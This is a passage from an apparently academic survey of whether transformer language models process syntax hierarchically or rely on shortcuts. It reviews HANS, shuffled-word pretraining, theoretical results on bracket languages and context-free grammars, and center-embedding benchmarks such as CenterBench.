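The finding about BERT has held up. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored about 10% on the lexical-overlap pairs that the heuristic gets wrong. A training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised this to 54%, though results varied widely between runs, and accuracy on MNLI dropped by less than a point. But BERT dates from 2018, and current models typically answer such questions from a prompt without fine-tuning on MNLI, so BERT's scores are weak evidence about them. *Metaphor and Large Language Models*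 (2025) hints that overlap still matters. On inference tests involving metaphors, Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to reason step by step, tended to be less accurate on datasets where premise and hypothesis had less text in common. This is only a correlation, and the harder datasets also tended to have longer sentences.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

HANS attributes the shortcut to fine-tuning. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, asked whether pretraining teaches a model much syntax to begin with. They pretrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words in every sentence so that none kept its original position. They then fine-tuned it on normal sentences and compared it with a RoBERTa pretrained and fine-tuned on normal sentences.

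The shuffled model scored only 3.3 points lower than the normal one on average. On MNLI it scored 82.6% against 86.1%. PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, was designed to require word order, but the shuffled model still scored 89.7% against 94.5%. A third model was trained on words sampled at random by frequency, so it could not learn which words occur together. It did 18 points worse than the normal one. Most of pretraining's benefit on these tasks therefore seems to come from learning which words occur together.

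That would be a large-scale lexical shortcut, but the tests account for part of the effect. When Sinha and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and tested the models on choosing singular or plural verbs in sentences with attractors, the normal model got 91% right and the shuffled one 59%, where guessing gives 50%. So the shuffled model had learned little about agreement, and either the fine-tuning tasks did not require such knowledge or the model learned enough of it during fine-tuning. Both seem to be true, since shuffling the fine-tuning data too lowered accuracy only slightly on two tasks and noticeably on the rest.

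Probes also failed to show the difference. Sinha and colleagues used a nonlinear probe to recover 80% of the links in dependency trees from the normal model, 69% from the shuffled one, and 74% from the model trained on random words. That last model wasn't trained on sentences, so it can't have learned to parse them, and the probe must have done most of the parsing itself.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffling had not removed all information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the tokens within a long word stayed in order, and the model could learn from them to recognize when one token follows another. A short sentence also has few possible arrangements, so shuffling often leaves two neighbors side by side. Even shuffling the tokens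 themselves leaves some information about positions, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

To show that the shuffled model had picked up some information about word order, they trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence from the model's vectors for those words. It was right about 80% of the time for the normal model, 65–72% for the shuffled one, and 50–53% for a model without any position information. They also tried harder tests, including WinoGrande, a large set of questions like who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To answer, a model has to know who explained and who listened. The shuffled model scored 55.7% and the normal one 62.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Across six tasks that depend more on context, the gap averaged 8.1 points, compared with 1.75 on two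 other tasks.

The reply weakens the claim that word order hardly matters in pretraining, but not the point that many standard tests can't distinguish a model with syntax from one that mostly knows word associations. The shuffled model had to rely on associations, so its scores show that shortcuts are enough for these tests, but not that a normally trained model uses them.

### Templates tied to a subject

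*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a shortcut based on grammar. It defines a syntactic template as a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb–verb–name–verb for "Where is Paris located?" One model tested in the paper answered "France" both to that question and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with the same sequence.

For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on about 21,600 statements of fact from four domains: locations, people, organizations and creative works. The wording was deliberately neutral ("is generally understood to have a fundamental association with"), but each domain had its own template. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly when they were phrased in their own domain's template and 40% when they were phrased in another domain's. It still scored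 93% when the template was kept but some words were replaced by their opposites. The smaller models behaved much the same way, so increasing model size within this range did not prevent reliance on the templates.

The nonsense question is a fairly unusual case. When Shaib and colleagues filled the templates with random words of the right parts of speech, the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 13%. The template had a strong effect on fluent sentences, but it was seldom enough by itself to produce the expected answer. The researchers had also built the correlation into the fine-tuning data, where it held without exception, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned it. It would be more interesting to know whether this happens with ordinary data.

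Shaib and colleagues then turned to FlanV2, a widely used collection of instructions and answers with a separate set of templates for each task. OLMo-2-7B, which was trained on this data, fell from 85% to 48% accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets when the prompts moved from familiar templates to unfamiliar ones, with synonyms replacing some of the words. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama-4-Maverick stayed at 33%. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2.

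Another reason for caution is that the researchers couldn't look up which templates went with which examples, so they counted a template as "in-domain" for an example if the model got that example right with the template's original wording. This would make accuracy higher in-domain even if the model's only problem were that some prompts are unclear. The OLMo-2 fine-tuning experiment doesn't have this problem and is the stronger evidence. Neither experiment included reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

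This shortcut is positional in a sense, but the positions hold grammatical categories, so a model has to recognize an adverb or a past participle to use it, though it doesn't need a syntactic tree. Models can also produce sentence patterns they haven't seen. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training set.

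### Good-enough processing and the mixed view

If a model gets a sentence wrong, the sentence's structure did not determine its answer, but the model may still have represented that structure. SPINN had the tree and did not use it. With "The slogan on the posters", the subject pulled the models towards "was" and the attractor pulled them, more weakly, towards "were". Even if the attractor's pull had been stronger in some sentence, the subject would still have had an effect. If errors showed that structure was absent, it would also have to be absent in people, who make attraction errors throughout their lives.

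People misread sentences too. In a 2001 experiment by Christianson and others, which McCoy and colleagues recount, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". The grammar requires "the violin" to be the subject of "gathered", so the sentence doesn't say what Jerry played. Yet some participants answered yes when asked whether Jerry played the violin. In 2002 Fernanda Ferreira, Karl Bailey and Vittoria Ferraro called such readings "good-enough" representations. On their account, people often settle for an interpretation that serves their purpose, even if the sentence's full structure doesn't support it.

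The violin sentence is also the kind of premise that HANS uses against the subsequence heuristic, so people and BERT can be compared on the same test. People recruited online got 76% of a sample of HANS right, and linguists got 97%. The online participants did about equally well whether the heuristics gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), while BERT's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the heuristics were wrong. People's errors on HANS therefore came mostly from something other than these heuristics. Similar errors can also have different causes. Von der Malsburg and Padó point out that psychologists usually attribute attraction in people to the way a limited memory retrieves the subject, and transformers don't have that limit.

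Good-enough processing is still a useful model for a third position, the mixed view, which holds that a transformer computes some syntactic structure and also relies on shortcuts. On this view, both affect the same prediction, and the balance depends on the sentence and the training data. Futrell and Mahowald's position is close to this one. Griffiths and colleagues take a related position on the broader question of whether neural networks process symbols. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between a network that simply implements a symbolic system, such as a grammar, and one that works so differently that symbols don't help explain it. They add that people also fall short of rule-like ideals, so a system that follows rules imperfectly may describe human behavior better than one that follows them exactly.

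The evidence so far fits the mixed view better than either extreme. The number of "posters" would not affect the predictions of a model that relied only on structure, and a model that relied on the nearest noun would not favor the correct verb by a factor of 30 after "The slogan on the posters". But no result could count against the mixed view if every correct answer is attributed to structure and every error to a shortcut.

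To test the view that models use both syntactic structure and shortcuts, researchers have to specify the shortcut and its strength before the experiment. The strength of an attractor in one construction should then predict the errors in another. The simplest version, in which each noun adds a fixed amount to the probability of a verb that agrees with it in number, fails. A plural attractor shifted the balance between singular and plural verbs by 2.3 bits after "slogan" and hardly at all after "slogans", and in the sentences about marines and officers the shift sometimes went the wrong way. A better version would have to explain why the attractor's influence depends on the subject and the construction.

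A second prediction is that if structure and word associations compete, models should be less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, and the gap should grow as the structure gets harder to compute. CenterBench, a set of questions about center-embedded sentences, tests this by pairing plausible sentences with implausible ones that have the same structure. A gap that stayed the same at every depth of embedding would count against competition.

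Training a model on counterexamples to a shortcut is another test. If the model already represents syntactic structure but uses the shortcut instead, a modest number of counterexamples should correct it, and the improvement should carry over to constructions they don't include. If the structure is missing, the model should mostly learn the new constructions one at a time. The HANS experiment had mixed results, with perfect transfer to subject–object swaps and none to passives. It also used 30,000 extra examples, too many to show whether a modest number is enough. Repeating it with a current model and a few hundred examples would be more informative.

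If models use both structure and shortcuts, the most direct prediction is that disabling the parts of the network that carry the shortcut should reduce attraction errors and leave ordinary agreement intact, while disabling the parts that carry the structure should leave a model that follows the shortcut. Researchers have reported coexisting subnetworks that follow different rules, and separate components for hierarchical and linear grammars, so this prediction should be testable. If every intervention that weakened the shortcut damaged the structure to the same degree, there would be little reason to describe them as two competing mechanisms.

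## What transformers can compute in principle

If transformers couldn't track phrases inside phrases, they would have to use shortcuts to get verbs right, and both the hierarchical view and the mixed view would be wrong. They might have this limit because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it processes a five-word sentence and a five-hundred-word sentence in the same number of steps, whereas the usual procedures for building a tree take more steps for longer sentences. Theorists study the question by proving either that some setting of a transformer's weights performs a task or that no setting does.

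### Brackets as a model of nesting

Many of the proofs concern Dyck languages. A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested bracket strings with a given number of bracket types. With round and square brackets, it contains "( [ ] )" but not "( [ ) ]". A context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that rewrite one symbol as a sequence of symbols, needs only three rules to generate it:

$$X \to \varepsilon, \qquad X \to (\,X\,)\,X, \qquad X \to [\,X\,]\,X,$$

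where $\varepsilon$ is the empty string. Because $X$ appears inside its own brackets, the rules can nest brackets without limit. The nesting depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so it is 2 after "( [" and 1 after "( [ ]".

English agreement can have the same nested structure. In "The cats that the dog chases meow", the singular subject "dog" and its verb "chases" sit between the plural subject "cats" and its verb "meow". If "(" stands for a plural subject and "[" for a singular one, with the verbs as closing brackets, the sentence becomes "( [ ] )". Chomsky and Marcel Schützenberger proved that one can obtain every context-free language from a Dyck language by filtering its strings with a finite-memory pattern and then replacing symbols. So a model that couldn't match brackets would have difficulty with context-free grammars generally.

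The bracket analogy omits a step, though. A bracket's shape shows whether it opens or closes, but nothing about the word "cabinet" shows that it isn't the subject in "The keys to the cabinet". A transformer processing English has to identify the subject before it can match it to a verb.

### Hahn's limit on unbounded nesting

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a transformer can't model a Dyck language reliably once the strings get long enough. The argument for ordinary attention follows the influence of a single symbol. If all of a head's matching scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, the largest weight that one token among $n$ can receive is

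$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+(n-1)\,e^{-A}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

Suppose $A = 3$. A head can then put up to about 95% of its weight on one token in a string of 20 tokens, but at most 0.4% in a string of 100,000. The MLP blocks can enlarge a difference only by a fixed factor, and the number of layers is fixed. So if one symbol other than the last changes, the effect on the vector from which the model predicts the next symbol shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

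The correct closing bracket can depend on a single earlier symbol. If a long string ends in a closing bracket while an earlier "(" is still open, the next closing bracket must be ")". If that "(" is changed to "[", the next closing bracket must be "]". The model's final vectors for the two strings are almost identical, so it has to give nearly the same probabilities after both. Hahn shows that, in the limit of long strings, the model's loss on the choice between ")" and "]" is at least that of a coin flip, even though the string determines the answer.

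This limits the model's confidence more than its accuracy, since a model that gave the right bracket a probability of 50.1% would still rank it first every time. Hahn couldn't rule that out, and explains that equally strong limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. The result is stronger for hard attention, an idealization in which each head copies from the single position with the highest score. Hahn shows that a small share of the symbols can be fixed so that they capture the heads' attention, which leaves the output dependent on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Whether the brackets balance depends on all the remaining symbols, so such a transformer fails even with one bracket type.

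Both proofs assume that the number of layers and heads stays the same as the strings grow. The proof for ordinary attention also assumes that the weights stay the same size and that every operation is smooth, meaning a small change in its input can't cause a disproportionately large change in its output. Both results describe what happens as string length grows without bound. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, someone could build a transformer that makes no errors on shorter strings, though it may need more layers or heads, or larger weights, as the maximum increases.

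### Matching brackets by counting

Two years later, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, studied the case where nesting depth never exceeds some limit $D$. They constructed a two-layer transformer that predicts which brackets can come next. One layer computes the current depth, and the other looks up the most recent opening bracket at that depth.

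In a string such as "( [ ]", a head in the first layer gives equal weight to every symbol so far and averages $+1$ for each opening bracket and $-1$ for each closing one. At position $i$ the result is $d_i/i$, the depth divided by the position, so the same depth gives different numbers at different positions. To cancel the $i$, the network forms the pair $\left(\tfrac{d_i}{i}, \tfrac{D+2-d_i}{i}\right)$ and applies layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a vector to a fixed length. This produces a unit vector $u_i$ whose direction depends only on the depth.

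In the second layer, a head at position $i$ scores each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by

$$20D^2\,(u_i \cdot u_j) + 2\,o_j + \frac{j}{n},$$

where $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and $n$ is the length of the input. The first term is largest when the depths are equal, the second favors opening brackets, and the third favors later positions. With $D = 3$ and $n = 10$, and leaving out the special marker that starts the string, the scores computed at "]" are:

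| Symbol | Depth | Pair before rescaling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | (1, 4) | 182.1 |
| [ | 2 | (1, 1.5) | 171.7 |
| ] | 1 | (1/3, 4/3) | 180.3 |

The pairs for "(" and "]" point in the same direction, so the network selects "(" and predicts ")" as the next closing bracket. A rule that took the nearest opening bracket would select "[" and predict "]". In the English version, after "The cats that the dog chases", the counting method selects "cats" and predicts "meow", while the nearest-opener rule selects "dog" and predicts "meows". The preference for later positions matters when the same depth occurs more than once. After "( ) [", both opening brackets are at depth 1, but only the later one is still open.

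These constructions don't contradict Hahn. His proof for hard attention doesn't apply when nesting depth is limited, and the two-layer network doesn't meet his assumptions. Its layer normalization scales a pair of numbers up to a fixed magnitude, even though they may be tiny late in a long string, so it isn't smooth in the sense his proof requires. The matching head also has to pick out a single position, although the scores of two opening brackets at the same depth can differ by as little as $2/n$. Yao and colleagues extend the construction to unlimited depth by also giving the network the string's length as input. All of these constructions need numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the string's length, because the network can't otherwise tell all the positions apart.

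The mechanism finds the right bracket, as a hierarchical rule would, but it does so by counting and lookup, without ever combining "[ ]" into a unit. It can look back at the string whenever it needs an open bracket, so it doesn't store a list of them, and its vectors don't have to grow with the depth limit as a recurrent network's memory does. A transformer could therefore pass every test of bracket matching without computing anything a linguist would call a constituent.

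Yao and colleagues also give a construction that does resemble building a tree, using hard attention and $D+1$ layers. In each layer, every unmatched bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on the side where its partner should be, and if the two fit together, the network marks both as matched. On "( [ ] )", one layer matches the square brackets, and the next skips them and matches the round ones. The number of layers in this construction sets a hard limit on nesting depth. A transformer can therefore solve this task with or without working from smaller units to larger ones, and no result about capacity can show which method a trained model uses.

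### From brackets to grammars

A parser for a real grammar also has to find where each phrase begins and ends and what kind of phrase it is. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, study how much computation this takes. They note that transformers with a fixed number of layers can recognize Dyck languages of any depth, provided that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Nesting alone therefore doesn't make a context-free language hard for these transformers. But unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false, they can't evaluate arbitrarily long true/false formulas such as "(true or false) and true", which also form a context-free language.

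Jerad and colleagues therefore allow two extra resources. Looping repeats the same block of layers, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Padding adds blank tokens after the input, whose vectors the model can use as working space. They prove that, for any context-free grammar, a transformer with enough of both can decide whether the grammar generates a given string. For an input of $N$ tokens, the requirements grow as follows.

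| Grammar | Repetitions | Blank tokens | Blank tokens when $N = 20$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | $\log N$ | $N^6$ | 64 million |
| Unambiguous | $\log^2 N$ | $N^3$ | 8,000 |
| Unambiguous and linear (at most one phrase symbol on the right of each rule) | $\log N$ | $N^2$ | 400 |

The algorithm needs few repetitions because it cuts the tree near its middle. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the size, so about $\log N$ rounds of cutting reduce it to single words. A cut takes out one phrase and leaves the rest of the tree with a hole in it, for example "a noun phrase covering words 1 to 5, if words 4 and 5 form a noun phrase". Describing such a piece takes four positions, two for the outer edges and two for the hole, so there are on the order of $N^4$ pieces. Each piece has on the order of $N^2$ possible cuts, and the right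 one isn't known in advance. Trying them all at once takes on the order of $N^6$ blank tokens.

An unambiguous grammar gives each string at most one tree. The algorithm can then work upward from the words, and between any two candidate phrases there is at most one chain of steps by which establishing one establishes the other. It doesn't have to store every way to split each piece, which reduces the padding to $N^3$, but it has to search along these chains in every round, which adds the extra factor of $\log N$. The smaller padding doesn't apply to English, because sentences like "The boy saw the man with binoculars" have two trees, so a grammar that covers them is ambiguous.

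These resources are sufficient, but nobody has shown that all of them are necessary. For a transformer that attends only to earlier tokens, as most language models do, the proofs use one more factor of $N$. Language models don't ordinarily have loops that lengthen with the input or millions of blank tokens, so the theorem applies to a related architecture rather than to the models in use. It does show that a transformer-like network can succeed with far fewer sequential steps than the sentence has words.

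If the grammar has no recursion, a transformer needs neither loops nor padding. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer that predicts the next word for grammars whose trees all have the same depth $d$. Their construction can make the total probability of ungrammatical next words as small as desired after any beginning of a sentence. The transformer consists of $d$ ordinary transformer blocks followed by $5d + 7$ feedforward layers without attention.

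The transformer blocks in this construction build the tree from the bottom up, composing larger phrases from smaller ones. Given the shape of the tree, an attention head gathers the positions that belong to one phrase, and the MLP looks up which grammar rule combines them. In "the keys to the cabinet", one block would identify "the cabinet" as a noun phrase, a later block would identify "to the cabinet" as a prepositional phrase, and a still later block would identify the whole string as a noun phrase. The construction also keeps the grammar symbols linearly separable, meaning that a linear map can tell noun phrase vectors from prepositional phrase vectors. If trained models worked this way, linear probes would be the right tool for finding constituents in them.

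Because the heads in this construction attend by position alone, the network needs a separate head in each block for every possible tree shape. The size of its feedforward layers also grows with the number of shapes and with the square of the number of rules. Twenty words can form about 1.8 billion different binary trees, though a depth limit would exclude some of them. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds aren't tight for real collections of parsed text. They also built in the linear separability by giving each symbol its own neurons, so it shows that such a code is possible but not that training would favor it.

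### Writing out intermediate steps

All of this concerns a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes. As Boman (2026) describes in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, the model adds each token it generates to the text that every later pass takes as input. This makes a conclusion from the top layer available to the bottom layer of the next pass, which can't happen within one pass. The written tokens supply extra sequential steps and a memory that persists between them.

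To track nested brackets, a model could write down the list of open brackets after each symbol. For "( [ ]" it would write "(", then "( [", then "(". Each step requires only the previous list and the next symbol, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved that intermediate tokens can make a transformer more powerful, and that how much depends on the number of tokens it may write. Boman notes that the written steps can also be wrong and that later passes need not use them.

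This matters less for agreement than for reasoning problems. A model assigns probabilities to "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" in one pass, and the minimal-pair tests measure those probabilities. If a model gets a deeply nested sentence right only after writing out an analysis, it has the relevant knowledge in some form, but its ordinary next-word predictions may still rely on shortcuts.

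### From capacity to trained models

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them, because a shortcut may improve prediction sooner. Jerad and colleagues stress this gap themselves, and looping and padding gave their trained networks only modest gains. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, networks with either of two standard position encodings handled bracket strings of training length almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) is somewhat encouraging, because its trained networks attended to the correct preceding bracket, much as the counting construction would.

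The impossibility results have the opposite weakness. Hahn's limit applies as strings grow without bound, but English sentences rarely nest clauses more than three deep or run to hundreds of words. At such lengths an attention head can still put nearly all its weight on one word, as the 20-token example shows. So the theorem gives no reason to expect a transformer to fail to identify the subject in "The cats that the dog chases meow".

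A network could also easily handle shallow nesting without a general rule. With two bracket types and a depth of at most three, there are only 15 possible lists of open brackets, including the empty one, and a network could learn a separate response to each. With eight types and a depth of ten, there are over a billion. Hahn recounts that linguists have usually argued that a grammar has to allow unlimited nesting to state the generalization properly, even if speakers never use it. Up to three levels of nesting, a model that had learned the 15 cases would predict the same verbs as one that had learned the general rule, so telling them apart would require testing a fourth level.

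Failure at the fourth level of nesting also wouldn't show that a model was using shortcuts at the third. The two-layer counting network has a depth limit built into its weights, and the layer-by-layer matcher is limited by its number of layers. Both compute nested dependencies correctly up to their limits and can go wrong beyond them.

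## Sentences nested inside sentences: how deep models can go

Center-embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another, is the closest thing English has to nested brackets. Each further clause placed in the middle of the previous one adds a level of depth.

| Depth | Sentence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cat that the dog chased meowed | The dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed |
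| 2 | The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed | The same, and the boy saw the dog |
| 3 | The cat that the dog that the boy that the teacher called saw chased meowed | The same, and the teacher called the boy |

The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects because a clause can resume only when the clause inside it has ended. At depth 3, the reader meets four subjects before the first verb. That verb goes with the last subject, "teacher", and the last verb goes with "cat". "The teacher called the boy that saw the dog that chased the cat that meowed" describes the same events but is easy to read because no clause interrupts another.

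The nearest-noun rule finds the right subject for the innermost verb but the wrong one for the rest. Most people also get lost by depth 2. In 1963 George Miller and Noam Chomsky attributed this to memory rather than grammar. The rule that attaches a clause to a noun works for any noun, including one inside such a clause, so the grammar sets no maximum depth. Linguists distinguish competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they manage in real time. One reason for the distinction is that people who can't follow a nested sentence by ear can often work it out with pencil and paper.

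The same distinction could apply to a transformer. A model that fails at depth 4 may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but not enough of something needed to apply it, such as layers. One could excuse any failure that way, so a defender of the hierarchical view should name the missing resource and show that more of it helps.

Deep nesting is rare. Fred Karlsson's 2007 study is the usual source for the claim that natural text seldom nests clauses more than two levels deep. A model therefore can't have memorized many deeply nested sentences, which makes them a good test of whether it has learned a general rule. But training also puts little pressure on it to learn to process them.

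### Two agreements at once

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences with two subjects and two verbs. In the short version, the inner subject comes right before its verb, as in "The keys that the man holds are". The long version puts three words between them, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are".

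On the short sentences, the largest GPT-2 made almost no errors on either verb, and the smaller ones got the outer verb wrong at most 20% of the time. On the long sentences, all four models did worse than chance on the inner verb, preferring the wrong form more often than the right one.

Performance on the inner verb fell below chance in one pattern of singular and plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". In the reverse pattern, "The key that the men near the cabinet hold", GPT-2 stayed above chance. A model that followed the nearest noun would have failed on both. GPT-2 also made more errors with singular subjects in general, and the two plural nouns in the failing pattern reinforced that bias toward plural verbs. Distance from the subject can't be the main problem either, because all the models stayed above chance on the outer verb, which is further from its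 subject.

The good scores on the short sentences are weaker evidence for hierarchy than they seem, because a model can get both verbs right by matching the first verb to the nearest noun and the second verb to the first noun. That method fails on the long sentences, where the noun nearest the first verb is "cabinets". On those sentences, the model does badly in one case but doesn't follow any simple shortcut throughout.

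The published version, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022), added two sizes of RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides of the verb. Both models fell below chance in both patterns. Two Italian models did badly even on the short sentences, probably because they had too little training. The conclusion also became slightly milder, which fits the results better. The preprint described a shortcoming in "recursive, structure-based, processing", while the published abstract says that syntactic processing in transformers is brittle compared with people's.

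Lakretz and colleagues had expected this failure in LSTMs because their earlier work found that only a few units in such a network carry a subject's number over a long distance. While those units hold the outer subject's number, the network has nowhere to store the inner subject's. A transformer has no obvious bottleneck like this, since it can look back at either subject. The team proposed no mechanism for its errors. The comparison with people came from the same earlier work, which used Italian. Like the models, people made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

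Andrew Lampinen replied that the comparison was unfair because the people had received instructions and training, while the models had to continue a sentence with no preparation. He gave two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, either two or eight example sentences before each test. Lappin (2026) summarizes the results in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With two examples, the version with 7 billion parameters did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion parameters beat people on almost every structure, and both versions improved with eight examples. Two examples also contain less information than the people's instructions did. Millière accepts Lampinen's interpretation and adds that people may also need some practice before they do well on the hardest sentences.

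Lampinen changed both the prompt and the model size, since even the smaller Chinchilla has over four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. But going from two examples to eight changed only the prompt, and it helped both Chinchilla models. Two example sentences may lead a model to predict more carefully written text with nested clauses, but they can hardly teach it how English verbs agree. Without such examples, a model may give some probability to the agreement errors that people make in nested sentences. On this reading, part of GPT-2's failure was one of performance rather than competence.

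A model could also have learned a temporary recipe from the examples, such as "the first verb goes with the second noun". That recipe works in every sentence of the long version, but it fails on more deeply nested sentences, which Lampinen also tested, so it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

In 2025 Daniel Hardt reported that GPT-4 could accurately answer questions about who did what in sentences nested up to three or four levels deep. His title includes the phrase "sparks of pure competence", which suggests a system that has people's grammatical knowledge but not their memory limits. But Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) point out in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* that Hardt did not control for plausibility. Without that control, a model can guess who did the chasing just from seeing "cat", "dog" and "chased" in the same sentence.

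### CenterBench

Madhusudan and colleagues built CenterBench, a set of 360 center-embedded sentences, to separate guessing from parsing. It has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences at each depth from 1 to 6. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones, and the researchers checked and corrected them. They made the implausible ones by listing typical verbs for each noun and then giving each noun the verb of another noun in the same sentence, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Both kinds follow the same syntactic pattern. Each sentence has between two nouns (at depth 1) and seven (at depth 6), and there are six questions about each noun, for a total of 9,720 questions.

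The six models formed three pairs: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Without reasoning, accuracy fell steadily from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6. At depths 1 and 2, accuracy was about the same on plausible and implausible sentences. From depth 3 on, the models did better on the plausible ones, and by depth 6 the average gap was over 9 points.

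The paper also reports a much larger figure for Claude, a median gap of 26.8 points, which it describes as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of depth and question type. A median over all depths need not match an average at one depth, but this one is hard to reconcile with Claude's detailed scores. The table shows those scores without extended thinking and groups the six question types into three classes of difficulty. A minus sign means Claude did better on the implausible sentences.

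| Depth | Easy, plausible | Easy, implausible | Gap, easy | Gap, medium | Gap, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 3.8 | 0.7 | −6.7 |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 6.6 | −1.7 | −3.4 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 17.2 | −1.5 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 34.0 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 83.9% | 51.0% | 32.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 37.9 | −1.7 | 2.4 |

Twelve of these 18 gaps are below 5 points, and the median gap is about 2.5. The figure of 26.8 is most likely Claude's median score on plausible sentences minus its median score on implausible ones. A difference between medians can be large even when most gaps are small. For example, if a model scored 20, 60 and 90 on three plausible sets and 20, 30 and 90 on the matching implausible ones, the median gap would be 0, but the medians would differ by 30. The average at depth 6 is small because it combines a 38-point gap on easy questions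 with almost no gap on the others.

So the effect of plausibility depends heavily on the question. These are the averages over the three models without reasoning, with examples for the sentence "The dog that the mailman startled barked". (The figure for causal sequence follows from the paper's other averages.)

| Type | Class | Example | Advantage of plausible sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Easy | What did the mailman do? | 27.6 points |
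| Agent | Easy | Who startled the dog? | 15.1 |
| Entity count | Medium | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 5.0 |
| Nested dependency | Medium | What did the entity that was startled do? | 1.8 |
| Causal sequence | Hard | What series of events led to the dog's action? | about 9 |
| Chain consequence | Hard | What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | −5.6 |

The 1.8 points on nested-dependency questions are weaker evidence for the hierarchical view than they appear, because nearly all of these questions can be answered from word position, without linking the two clauses. In "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", the entity that was seen "chased", and the entity that was chased "meowed". At any depth, the answer is the next verb after the one in the question. Agent questions have a similar shortcut, since whoever chased the cat is the next noun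 after "cat". Only the action questions force a model to match a noun to its verb across the clauses in between, and they show the largest effect of plausibility. We would expect this under the mixed view, because neither position nor a shallow reading gives the answer to these questions.

The reversed gap on chain-consequence questions is much harder to use as evidence. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models to wrong answers in plausible sentences. But the models scored only 14.8% on plausible sentences and 20.4% on implausible ones. The correct answer for the first noun in every sentence is "none", so a program that always answered "none" would score about 27%, averaged over the depths. The models probably didn't understand what "the consequence of the mailman's involvement" meant, and the gap may have little to do with syntax.

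Extended thinking raised most scores. At depth 6, Claude's accuracy on hard questions rose from 18.0% to 58.8% for plausible sentences and from 15.6% to 60.8% for implausible ones. On easy questions about implausible sentences, it rose from 43.0% to 91.9%, which cut the plausibility gap from 38 points to 3. The gap on easy questions shrank less for the other models, from 22 points to 10 for Gemini and from 26 to 21 for DeepSeek. Written reasoning gives a transformer extra sequential steps, and Claude's gains with those steps support a performance explanation of its errors. They don't show that Claude analyzes nested sentences when it has to answer at once.

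Thinking also lowered some scores. At depth 1, Claude's accuracy on medium questions about implausible sentences dropped from 95.0% to 82.5%, even though those sentences name only two characters. The counting question may have caused the drop, because many of the implausible verbs contain another noun, as in "delivered mail to". Similarly, all the reasoning models counted four entities in the plausible sentence "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case", because they included the case, while the answer key gives three. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute this to overthinking and overconfidence, but four is a defensible answer.

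### What the plausibility gap can tell us

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that a model that analyzed structure would do equally well on sentences with the same structure, so the widening gap shows that models stop using structure and rely on associations instead. Their premise is too strong, because a system can parse every sentence and still make mistakes, and it is sensible to favor the more plausible reading when the parse is uncertain.

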